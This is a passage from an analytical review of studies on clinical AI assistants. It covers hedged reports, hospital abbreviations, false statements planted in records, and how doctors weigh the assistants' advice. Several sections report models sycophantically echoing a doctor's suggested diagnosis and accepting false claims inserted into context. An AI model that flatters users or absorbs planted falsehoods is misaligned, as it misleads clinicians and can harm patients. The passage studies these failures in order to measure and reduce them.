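The shorthand query about the invented patient ended "?PE, cannot exclude CAP, not confident". "Not confident" describes the doctor's own reasoning, as does the statement Lopez and colleagues added. However, a radiologist who writes "cannot exclude embolism" may be describing the scan. If the patient moved and blurred the images, the radiologist is stating a fact about the test, and an assistant that ignores it has misread the result.

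Suppose the patient has a 15% chance of embolism before the scan, and that a clear scan detects 90% of clots and gives a false alarm in 5% of patients without one. A report of "no embolism" lowers her chance to about 2%, and a report of "embolism" raises it to about 76%. If the images are too blurred to show whether she has a clot, her chance is still 15%. An assistant that reads "cannot exclude embolism" as a negative result could help send her home with a clot, and one that reads it as a positive result could recommend blood thinners she probably doesn't need.

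The experiments by Lim, Oh and Lopez tested hedged opinions, so they can't show how well models handle hedging in reports. The oral radiology study comes closer to testing this. Its anonymous sentence reads like a line in a report, and its specialist's sentence used "consistent with", which radiologists often write when they don't want to commit themselves. Both sentences pulled the models strongly towards the diagnosis they named, which suggests that models may treat a cautious interpretation as a confident one. However, both sentences favoured a particular diagnosis, whereas a report that says "cannot exclude" often doesn't.

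A hospital could test this with its own records. It would take scan reports, change only the key phrase to "no embolism", "cannot exclude embolism", "possible embolism" or "probable embolism", and ask the assistant to estimate the chance of a clot for each version. It could then compare each estimate with how often past patients whose reports used that phrase turned out to have a clot. An assistant that gives the same estimate for "cannot exclude" and "probable" fails the test, even if its final diagnosis is right.

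### When an assistant should defer to rank

A title is useful evidence if people who hold it are right more often. Suppose the model thinks pneumonia is 70% likely and embolism 20%, and a clinician who has seen the patient says it is embolism. The model should multiply the odds of embolism against pneumonia by

$$\frac{P(\text{clinician says embolism} \mid \text{embolism})}{P(\text{clinician says embolism} \mid \text{pneumonia})}$$

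If a specialist recognises embolism 75% of the time and mistakes pneumonia for it 10% of the time, the ratio is 7.5, and embolism becomes more likely than pneumonia, at about 68%. If a student's figures are 50% and 25%, the ratio is 2, and pneumonia remains more likely, with embolism at about 36%. The model is right to respond differently to the same words, but the chance of embolism rises in both cases. A model that lowers its estimate of a diagnosis because a student suggested it is making an error, unless students are more likely to suggest that diagnosis for patients who don't have it than for patients who do.

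Zhu and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate when deference pays. If right advice from a clinician raises the model's accuracy by $G$ points and wrong advice lowers it by $L$, hearing the advice helps when the clinician is right more often than

$$\frac{L}{G + L}$$

A specialist's advice raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so the specialist had to be right more than about 39% of the time to help overall. The threshold is about 40% for Sonnet 5 and 44% for Qwen. Real specialists should exceed it on most cases, so the models' deference to them looks reasonable on average. The true threshold is probably higher, because doctors tend to be right on the easier cases, where the model needs no help. A medical student's advice lowered GPT-4o's and Sonnet 5's accuracy whether it was right or wrong, so even a student who was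 always right would not have helped them.

The same study also gave the models an invented record of how the physician and the model had each done on nine earlier cases. When the record showed the physician right and the model wrong on all nine, GPT-4o switched to the physician's answer in 18.8% of disagreements, Sonnet 5 in 16.6% and Qwen in 9.0%. Without a record, the rates were between 4% and 7%. A model that fully believed the record would have switched nearly every time, yet Zhu and colleagues present the switching as a weakness. The models still used the facts of the case. With that record, Sonnet 5 accepted 69.5% of the physician's right corrections and gave up its own right answer in 11.1% of trials.

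When the record showed that the physician had been wrong all nine times, correct advice from him lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 14.3 points. This is easier to justify than the similar treatment of the medical student. With no other information, a standard estimate gives someone who has been wrong nine times in a row a 1 in 11 chance of being right next time. A random guess among five options has a 1 in 5 chance, so avoiding the physician's choice is sensible if the record is true.

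A hospital could in principle give its assistant real records of this kind. A title is a poor substitute for them, and on a public chatbot anyone can claim to be a specialist. Thomas and colleagues noted that doctors' judgement about embolism tends to improve with experience, which supports giving some extra weight to a senior doctor's suspicion, but not to a doctor's country. Working at a famous hospital is at best weak evidence of a doctor's skill.

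A clinician's rank also doesn't show whether they have seen the patient. A medical student who has just examined the invented patient and found one calf swollen, a possible sign of a clot in the leg, may know more about this case than a specialist who has only read the triage note. Her query should mention the swelling, which the assistant can weigh without knowing her rank.

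## Abbreviations, shorthand and hospital style

The student who found the swollen calf would probably write "L calf swollen, ?DVT" and expect any colleague to understand that she suspects a clot in a deep vein of the left leg. Clinicians write this way because they have little time, and it usually works on their own ward. But an AI assistant may misinterpret an abbreviation, lose track of what a clipped question refers to, or accept a false statement because it reads like an entry in a hospital record.

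### One query, two readings

The shorthand query about the invented patient includes "LHF 4/7 ago", "COCP" and "?PE". If the assistant takes LHF to mean long-haul flight, then the flight four days ago, the combined pill and the doctor's suspicion of a clot all support a pulmonary embolism, and the assistant recommends a scan for one.

If the model takes LHF to mean left heart failure, the patient seems to have had heart failure four days ago. Heart failure can make people breathless by letting fluid build up in the lungs. This is called pulmonary oedema, which also shortens to "PE", so the first misreading makes a second one more likely. The assistant might then recommend a heart ultrasound and a drug to clear the fluid, which would suit a patient with heart failure but not this one.

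The word "ago" in the query suits a flight better than a lasting illness, and a strong model might well use that clue. But if the model misreads "LHF", the doctor may only notice if the answer spells the term out as "recent left heart failure" instead of repeating "recent LHF".

### Which shorthand models know

Exam questions rarely test this, but *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) tested it directly with two sets of questions. The first came from CASI, a public collection of snippets from clinical notes, each containing an acronym with more than one meaning. For example, "CVA" can mean a stroke (cerebrovascular accident) or the costovertebral angle, the part of the back that lies over a kidney. The researchers balanced the meanings so that a model could not score well by always picking the most common one. That left 5,887 snippets covering 59 acronyms and 147 meanings.

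Some CASI snippets spell out the abbreviated term elsewhere in the text, which reveals the answer. The researchers therefore built a second set, MedLingo, from the discharge notes of a single US hospital. It has 100 questions, each with barely enough context to show what kind of term is missing. In the paper's worked example, the researchers themselves wrongly expand "creat" as creatine, a compound found in muscle. Clinicians use it to mean creatinine, a waste product they measure to assess kidney function.

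On MedLingo, the original LLaMA models, which Meta released in 2023, got between 54% and 71% right, with the larger ones doing better. The newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 83%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 96%. Llama 3.3 scored only 76% on CASI. The researchers did not test Claude on CASI because the dataset might have been in its training data.

Models did better on terms that appeared more often in their training text. For each acronym and meaning in CASI, Jia and colleagues estimated how many training documents used the two together. The correlation between that number and accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across models. Greater exposure during training is a plausible explanation, but rare terms may also be harder for other reasons.

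The terms clinicians use most differ from those that appear most online, which is a problem for hospitals. The table compares the MedLingo hospital's notes with Dolma, a large public collection of training text.

| Shorthand | Meaning | Uses in the hospital's notes | Estimated documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| HKS | heel-knee-shin test (of coordination) | 6,457 | 1 |
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
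| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 82,950 | 111,475 |
| GBM | glioblastoma (a brain tumour) | 1,824 | 204,479 |

Across all 100 terms, the correlation between the two counts was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from zero. Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the question on AVSS, a routine abbreviation in this hospital's notes for no fever and normal vital signs.

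The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In a sample of Dolma documents, 92% of those using "BM" for bone marrow were research papers, while 56% of those using it for breast milk came from patient forums. A model trained mainly on medical papers would learn the first meaning much better than the second.

A model that scores 96% per term could misread far more than 4% of queries, because a query can contain many terms. The shorthand query about the invented patient has about ten. If errors were independent, the model would get at least one term wrong in about a third of such queries. The real rate should be much lower, because most of those ten, such as "HR" for heart rate, are common everywhere, and the risk comes mainly from the one or two that only a particular department uses.

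### Whether medical training helps

Developers often train general models further on medical text, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps the models understand hospital notes. Jia and colleagues found that MeLLaMA 13B scored 84% on MedLingo, compared with 61% for the general model it started from. However, its developers had trained it on notes from the same hospital that supplied the MedLingo terms. OpenBioLLM 70B, which was tuned on other medical text, scored 80%, slightly below the 83% of its general counterpart. This suggests that training on a hospital's own notes can teach a model that hospital's shorthand, but that training on general medical text may not.

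Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared a general version of Llama 3.1 8B with a medically tuned one on specialist terms from patient records, including abbreviations and words such as "hydromyelia". The general model picked the right definition from five options 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. The medical model was clearly worse at judging whether a term was jargon (53.1% against 58.8%, where guessing would score 50%), mostly because it labelled ordinary terms as specialist ones.

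That second task matters more for software that explains records to patients than for a doctor's query. The medical model's overconfidence is more relevant to the doctor. On both tasks it was wrong more often than its stated probabilities implied, so a hospital that used those probabilities to flag doubtful readings would miss some of them. Both models are small, though, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

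None of these experiments measured how a hospital's jargon affects the diagnosis. A model can fail to understand "AVSS" and still diagnose the patient correctly, or misread "LHF" and miss a clot. A hospital could measure that effect by taking real queries that use its local terms, having a clinician spell them out, and running both versions several times. It could use the same cases to check any software that expands abbreviations, since that can also pick the wrong meaning.

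### Questions that depend on earlier ones

A doctor who has just asked about a patient's creatinine may follow up with "eGFR?", another measure of kidney function. The term is clear, but the model has to work out the rest of the question from the conversation. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts models' performance. Their benchmark, PhysAssistBench, has 324 conversations based on real hospital records, with four queries in each. The assistant can search the record, question a simulated patient and enter orders.

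The researchers gave eight models short and full versions of the queries, keeping everything else the same. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then scored each answer by the share of marking criteria it met.

| What the doctor leaves out | Full version | Short version | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verb | "What is this patient's most recent eGFR?" | "eGFR?" | 2.2 points |
| The name of the finding | "Is that creatinine value consistent with Stage 3 CKD?" | The same question, with "it" in place of "that creatinine value" | 2.8 points |
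| The findings so far | A question that names the creatinine and eGFR results and asks whether the patient can safely stay on metformin | The same question, but starting "Given all of this" | 5.3 points |

(CKD is chronic kidney disease, and metformin is a diabetes drug that can be unsafe when the kidneys work poorly.)

The short version scored lower in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and query type. "Given all of this" was the only type that lowered every model's score, probably because the model has to decide which of several earlier findings matter. The results only partly support Du and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models cope better. On this type, GPT-5.4 lost 2.8 points, while Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6.4.

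Some of the loss may come from the wording of the full queries. In one printed conversation, the full query restates the patient's potassium level, and one marking criterion rewards an answer that states it. With the short query, the model has to find that number earlier in the conversation. The queries also came from a language model instructed to imitate a busy clinician, rather than from doctors, though human reviewers rated their realism at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

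Even with the full versions, the models met only 58–64% of the criteria on average, so short phrasing explains a small part of the shortfall. Scores were 26 points lower on queries that required questioning the patient than on those that needed only the record. This gap is much larger than the one between short and full versions, but it compares different queries, and those that required questioning the patient may have been harder anyway.

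Missing verbs may matter more when the assistant can act. When doctors asked them to enter an order, 14 models averaged 87% on queries that replaced a name with a pronoun, 91% on queries that used a phrase like "given all this", and 56% on queries that left out the verb. The three groups contained different orders, so the comparison is rough. Du and colleagues attribute the low average to ambiguity, because "Metformin 250 mg?" could be an instruction to prescribe the drug or a question about whether the patient already takes it. An assistant with permission to prescribe should ask which one the doctor means.

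These short queries all refer to something earlier in the conversation, but if a doctor starts a new conversation with "Given all of this", the model has no earlier messages to recover the missing facts from.

### False statements that read like a record

A discharge note or department protocol that a doctor pastes into an AI assistant may contain a mistake. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle false claims from different sources. It added a sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 medical questions. The sentence was a plain statement, a patient's belief, or a claim from an official-looking source such as a guideline, discharge note or protocol.

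Across 11 model configurations, the false sentence overturned 51.5% of the answers that had been right without it. The rate was 69.5% when the sentence cited an official source, 65.2% when it was a plain statement and 18.5% when it reported a patient's belief. Linzmayer and Elhadad found the same order when they attributed a bare answer to a guideline, to nobody or to the patient.

The models accepted false claims only about four points more often when they came from an official source than when they had no source. They already accepted most unsourced false claims, and attributing a claim to a patient made a much larger difference. So hospital style may be dangerous less because it sounds authoritative than because it often drops attributions. Suppose the invented patient tells the triage nurse she thinks she had asthma as a child, and the nurse writes "PMH asthma" (past medical history).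 Her uncertain memory now reads as fact, and it gives the model an easy explanation for her breathlessness.

The content of the claim mattered too. Invented exceptions to a rule overturned 64.1% of right answers and false thresholds 60.9%, compared with 20.9% for irrelevant but eye-catching details. Protocols consist largely of thresholds and exceptions, so a pasted false rule such as "no PE scan if temp >37.5" would be the kind of error that models are bad at rejecting.

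Zhou and colleagues found large differences between models. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate, which fell from 39.6% to 36.1% for GPT-5.4 but rose from 61.7% to 65.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A prompt warning that the added context might be false cut the rate by 10 to 14 points in the three models given it. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web and check its sources cut the rate on one set of very hard questions from 81.5% to 16.1%, but a smaller Gemini model still gave way on 40.7% of them.

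Some of these failures are more forgivable than they look from the numbers. Clinicians, students and researchers reviewed 89 of the altered questions and judged the original answer still correct in only 84% of them. An assistant should also normally follow its hospital's protocols, so ignoring a strange rule is not obviously right. The assistant would do better to point out the conflict and let the doctor decide.

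The same panel reviewed 89 answers to altered questions and found that 34 (38%) were wrong, had absorbed the false claim and could cause serious harm. The sample probably contains too many failures, since 84% of the reviewed answers were wrong, compared with 62% across the benchmark. The 38% is therefore not an estimate of how often a mistake in a record would lead to a dangerous answer.

### Discharge notes and forum posts

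An even larger experiment, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026), seems to show a stronger effect of style. According to Science-Based Medicine, the researchers sent more than 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, asking whether medical texts contained false information. The models accepted 46% of the false claims in hospital discharge notes but only 9% of those in posts from Reddit's health forums. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, describes a note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk. Several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

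Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, says in the announcement that how a claim is written has more effect on these models than whether it is correct. The gap between 46% and 9% is weak evidence for that, because the discharge notes and the Reddit material contained different claims. According to Mount Sinai, the notes were real ones with an invented recommendation added, while the Reddit material consisted of common health myths. The models were probably trained on many articles debunking the myths and none debunking the invented recommendations. A fair test of style would put the same false claim into a note and a forum post.

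Other changes to the wording of a claim had small effects in the experiment. Adding that a senior doctor endorsed the claim raised acceptance from 32% to 35%, while most other rhetorical devices, such as saying that everyone agrees, lowered it. Science-Based Medicine also reports that acceptance ranged from about 11% for GPT-4o to as much as 64% for a small Gemma model, and that medically tuned models often did worse than general ones.

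The prompt asked these models to look for errors, which is an advantage an assistant usually lacks. A doctor who pastes in a discharge note normally wants a summary or a plan. But most of the models named in these accounts are now old or small, so the rates could be lower on a current system.

### Where professional language helps

Professional language helps when it contains information that ordinary words leave out. "Costovertebral angle tenderness" means that pressing or tapping over a kidney hurts, which suggests a kidney infection, whereas "back pain" has many possible causes. The benefit comes from the extra finding rather than the technical style, which is consistent with Yun and colleagues, who found no protection from technical wording alone.

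A model's tendency to rely on the record also helps when the record is right, as it usually is. In one version of their test, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a supporting statement for every answer option, one true and several false. On the hardest of their exam-style sets, average accuracy rose from 48.7% with no statements to 56.3%, but the models also abandoned about a quarter of the answers they had originally got right.

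Clinicians can keep most of the benefit of professional language by writing local terms in full and saying where a claim came from. "Patient reports childhood asthma" is only two words longer than "PMH asthma", and it marks the diagnosis as unconfirmed.

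## What clinicians do with the answer

The doctor in the invented case suspects pneumonia, types "This is pneumonia, right?" and reads that pneumonia is the most likely diagnosis. She starts the antibiotic with more confidence because she now seems to have two opinions in favour of that diagnosis, although her own suspicion helped produce the second. If she copies the reply into the patient's notes, the next clinician may include it in a query, and the same suspicion would then count a third time.

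Some doctors consult assistants this way. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026). Nine described using AI to check a view they had already formed. One, who had no senior doctor to ask, said they would "really just want it confirmed". Most also used AI to find diagnoses they had missed, and one of them described the ideal: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

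An assistant that has seen the doctor's list is less likely to offer new ideas. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had some of their 70 US physicians paste their own diagnoses into a customised GPT-4 along with the case. The model was told to work independently, but its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 cases where the model had answered first. When Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o lists that doctors had written in this research, the share of its answers with at least three of the doctor's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

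In the trial, 96–97% of the physicians said that seeing the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own lists. Whether that added confidence was justified depends on how often the assistant would have agreed with a wrong list.

### What the assistant's agreement is worth

Suppose a doctor tells a model that its diagnosis is wrong and argues for her own. Let $c$ be the chance that the model switches to her diagnosis if she is right, and $s$ the chance that it switches if she is wrong. If it switches, she should multiply the odds that she is right by $c/s$, just as a model should update the odds of a diagnosis when a specialist suggests it.

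Both rates come from arguments that Lopez and colleagues staged between doctors and models. The ratio is 1.03 for GPT-4o and about 4.2 for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The last two columns of the table apply these rates to a doctor who is right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1).

| Model | Comes round if she is right | Comes round if she is wrong | Chance she is right if it comes round | Chance she is right if it holds out |
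|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 80.5% | near 0% |
| Qwen3 80B, standard | 93.5% | 74.6% | 83% | 51% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 86.4% | 45.7% | 88% | 50% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 94% | 76% |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 88% | 79% |

When GPT-4o comes round to a doctor's view in an argument, her confidence that she is right should rise by half a percentage point. Its refusal to agree would be a strong warning that she may be wrong, but this happens in fewer than 1% of arguments. High-reasoning GPT-5 comes round in only about 22% of arguments, so its refusal should hardly worry her, but its agreement should raise her confidence by 14 points. A doctor needs to know which kind of model she is using to interpret its reply.

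These figures are rough because $c$ comes from runs where the model had first picked a wrong diagnosis, and $s$ from runs where it had first picked the right one. If both rates came from the same cases, the ratio could be higher or lower.

The 80% also needs adjusting, because in these experiments the model had already chosen a different diagnosis before the doctor argued, and that disagreement is evidence against her. Suppose she is right 80% of the time and the model 60%, independently, and exactly one of them is right about this patient. The odds that the doctor is right are $0.8 \times 0.4$ to $0.2 \times 0.6$, which gives her a 73% chance. If high-reasoning GPT-5 then switches to her diagnosis, her chance rises to 92%. If GPT-4o switches, her chance stays at 73%, so she should end the conversation less confident than she began it.

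A doctor who names her diagnosis in the opening query gets even less information, because she never sees whether the model would have suggested a different one if she hadn't named hers.

### When the advice is wrong

Researchers were studying how doctors respond to bad computer advice before chatbots arrived in hospitals. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease explained each patient's respiratory failure. They worked on two cases without AI, then on three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

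Working alone, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3. Half the participants also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray influenced each prediction. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The biased models still lowered these participants' accuracy by 9.1 points, and the 2.3-point difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

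Experience gives some protection against wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so these figures are probably close to a worst case.

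AI training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the junction between nerve and muscle. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that nobody had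 done.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physician's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. The second group's averages include three cases with sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered diagnostic reasoning scores by about 28 points on each. Physicians could choose whether to consult the AI, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did.

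Nobody in the trial worked without the AI, so it shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but not that it is worse than no advice. In the same group's trial of 60 AI-trained physicians, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, access to a model raised scores from 42.6% to 71.4%, or by 27.5 points after adjustment. A loss of 28 points on the flawed cases could therefore mean that the bad advice misled physicians who would otherwise have been right, or that they missed out on the usual help. The cases may have differed in difficulty, so the comparison is loose. Jabbour and colleagues' result is better evidence of harm, since their participants did worse with biased advice than alone.

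### Citations and explanations

Many medical assistants now cite sources, partly so that doctors can catch mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. The researchers' assistant, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and shows the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and decided whether to change their own.

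The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46, 37 improved and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table shows what they did when they disagreed with CORA and one of the two was right.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
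| CORA was wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a source seemed to back a wrong answer, physicians resisted it 34.8% of the time instead of 92%. The difference is too large to be chance, even with only 48 decisions. But the researchers did not vary the citations, and every physician judged the sources after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it, in which case the citation did not change her mind. An experiment that attached good sources, irrelevant sources or no sources to the same wrong answer would show whether citations have this effect.

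The physicians were also reasonable to trust apparent support on this test. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements in the first column. The physicians ended up right in 101, so they would have done better by accepting CORA's answer every time. Chanda and colleagues rightly treat the 15 abandoned answers as a safety problem, but physicians who trusted supported answers less would probably have made more mistakes overall on these questions.

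A leading query could make apparent support a much poorer guide to whether an answer is right. If the doctor in the invented case asks which antibiotic to start for pneumonia, the assistant may find a guideline that fully supports the drug it recommends. She can check the citation, find it accurate and still miss the clot, because the guideline is not evidence that this patient has pneumonia. The CORA study could not detect this kind of error because the assistant received every question in its exam wording.

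The form of the answer may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, while others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone. The other two formats brought no clear benefit.

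Radiologists followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they adopted it in 63–80% of cases, compared with 25–31% for a wrong single diagnosis and 30% for a wrong diagnosis with reasoning. This is worrying because doctors who ask for a differential diagnosis usually get a ranked list. However, GPT-4 gave a wrong top diagnosis in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one or two odd cases could account for much of the difference. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a ranked list (65% for the top diagnosis). When the researchers kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of the reasoning disappeared. The reasoning may have helped mainly by giving radiologists better advice, not by helping them spot errors.

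### Warning the doctor about a doubtful answer

An assistant could also tell the doctor how far to trust each answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 AI-trained physicians. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their general expectations. The other rated the accuracy of each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light colour, using the average of ratings from three models from different families.

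The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is an encouraging result from an easy change, though the true benefit could be quite small. The researchers tested the two cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it showed the physicians which recommendations to doubt, whereas a benchmark score is the same for every case.

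Qazi and colleagues call the cues a nudge, but the traffic light also adds the assessments of three other models. This check should work best on planted errors, because other models can detect that the altered recommendation no longer fits the case. Mistakes that models make on their own may be harder to catch if several models tend to make the same ones. If the checking models also receive a leading query such as "This is pneumonia, right?", the doctor's suspicion can sway them too, and a green light would then add to her false confidence. A hospital that builds such a check should give the checking models the clinical facts without the doctor's opinion, and test the check on errors that its own assistant has made.

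### Good advice that doctors reject

Doctors also lose a lot of accuracy by ignoring correct answers. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists. The clinicians could name up to three diagnoses per case. Those without AI included the right one in 37.2% of cases, and those who saw GPT-5's suggestions after a first attempt included it in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

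In 178 cases the clinician's first attempt was wrong and GPT-5 was right. The clinicians adopted the right diagnosis in 85 of them, or 47.8%. Only one of 69 answers that began right became wrong after a wrong suggestion. This may overstate how well clinicians resist wrong suggestions, because the 69 appear to be all the answers that began right, including those where GPT-5 agreed. The control group also had no other resources to consult, which makes the benefit of AI look larger than it would be in a hospital where clinicians can look things up.

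These clinicians rejected about half of the good advice, while many of the physicians in the CORA study gave up right answers. The tasks may explain the difference. Switching answers on a multiple-choice test is easy, whereas a specialist who has written down her own diagnosis may need more persuading. Either way, a hospital that only warns its doctors against trusting the assistant could lose more right diagnoses than it saves. It would do better to measure both how often doctors reject good advice and how often they give up right answers.

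### Studying the whole loop

All these trials varied the advice, and none let doctors word the query. The wrong answers came from researchers, biased software or a model's own mistakes on a standard question. Errors that stem from a doctor's own wording may be harder to notice. A physician who suspects myasthenia gravis has a reason to question a reply of ALS, but one who already suspects ALS does not. The trials may therefore understate how often doctors accept errors that they suggested themselves.

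Lopez and colleagues studied how phrasing affects the model's output, but they say they did not measure how that output affects doctors' decisions.

Everett and colleagues come closest to studying both how clinicians' input affects the AI's answer and how that answer affects clinicians' decisions. In one arm of their trial, 43 physicians wrote their own answers, pasted them in with the case, read the AI's analysis and its critique of their diagnoses, and then revised. Their average score rose from 75% to 82%. Physicians in a second arm, where the AI answered first, averaged 85%. The researchers also gave the final diagnosis and next steps a separate score from 0 to 4. In the first arm, this score rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point.

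Even with the model echoing physicians, the loop helped far more often than it hurt. But the trial doesn't show how much more it might have helped without the echoing. The researchers did not report whether the model had repeated the physician's mistake in the 12 cases that got worse, or in the many that stayed the same. The critique may also have offset some of the physician's steering of the model, and ordinary chatbots don't normally provide one.

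Another trial shows that the loop can operate even if the doctor never states an opinion. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half of them, an assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses based only on what was said. The doctor's questions therefore determined which facts it received, just as a doctor's summary of a case determines which facts a chatbot receives.

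Doctors included the right diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant's help and 62.3% without it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it put it first in 55.8% of consultations. The assistant also ran unseen in the background of the unassisted consultations, and when it was wrong there, doctors made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant. Doctors in the unassisted consultations couldn't have copied the assistant, so difficult cases probably misled both, and the doctors' choice of questions may have too. In either case, agreement between a doctor and the assistant is weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who each took their own history.

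Records from ordinary practice can't yet separate these effects. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a review, cites 102,059 virtual visits in which clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. They had access to the list when they chose, so the figure reflects both good suggestions and the AI's influence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. This is reassuring evidence against wholesale copying, but a few changed diagnoses would be hard to detect this way.

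Combining two of the experiments gives a rough estimate of how many more missed diagnoses go uncorrected when the doctor's input misleads the assistant. When a doctor has missed a diagnosis, the assistant can help only if it names the diagnosis and she accepts it. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment, misleading input lowered the models' scores by 5.4 points on average, and the score of the chat version of GPT-5 by 10.4 points. If doctors accept correct suggestions 47.8% of the time, as they did in the kidney trial, misleading input would leave about 3 more of every 100 missed diagnoses uncorrected on average, and about 5 with that version of GPT-5. The estimate leaves out the effect of false reassurance, such as a doctor cancelling a scan because the assistant agreed with her.

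A direct test would record each doctor's first diagnosis, then randomly send the assistant either her query as written or the same query without her opinion. She would make a final decision after reading the reply. The researchers would compare decisions between the two versions of the query, separately for doctors who were initially right and those who were initially wrong, since including the opinion should help the first group and hurt the second.

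Such a trial would need about 1,400 missed diagnoses in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Doctors had missed the diagnosis in 25 of the 92 real submissions that Lopez and colleagues reused. At that rate, each arm would need more than 5,000 cases, about 35 times as many as Everett and colleagues had in the arm where physicians pasted in their answers.

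## Deciding whether software should rewrite the query

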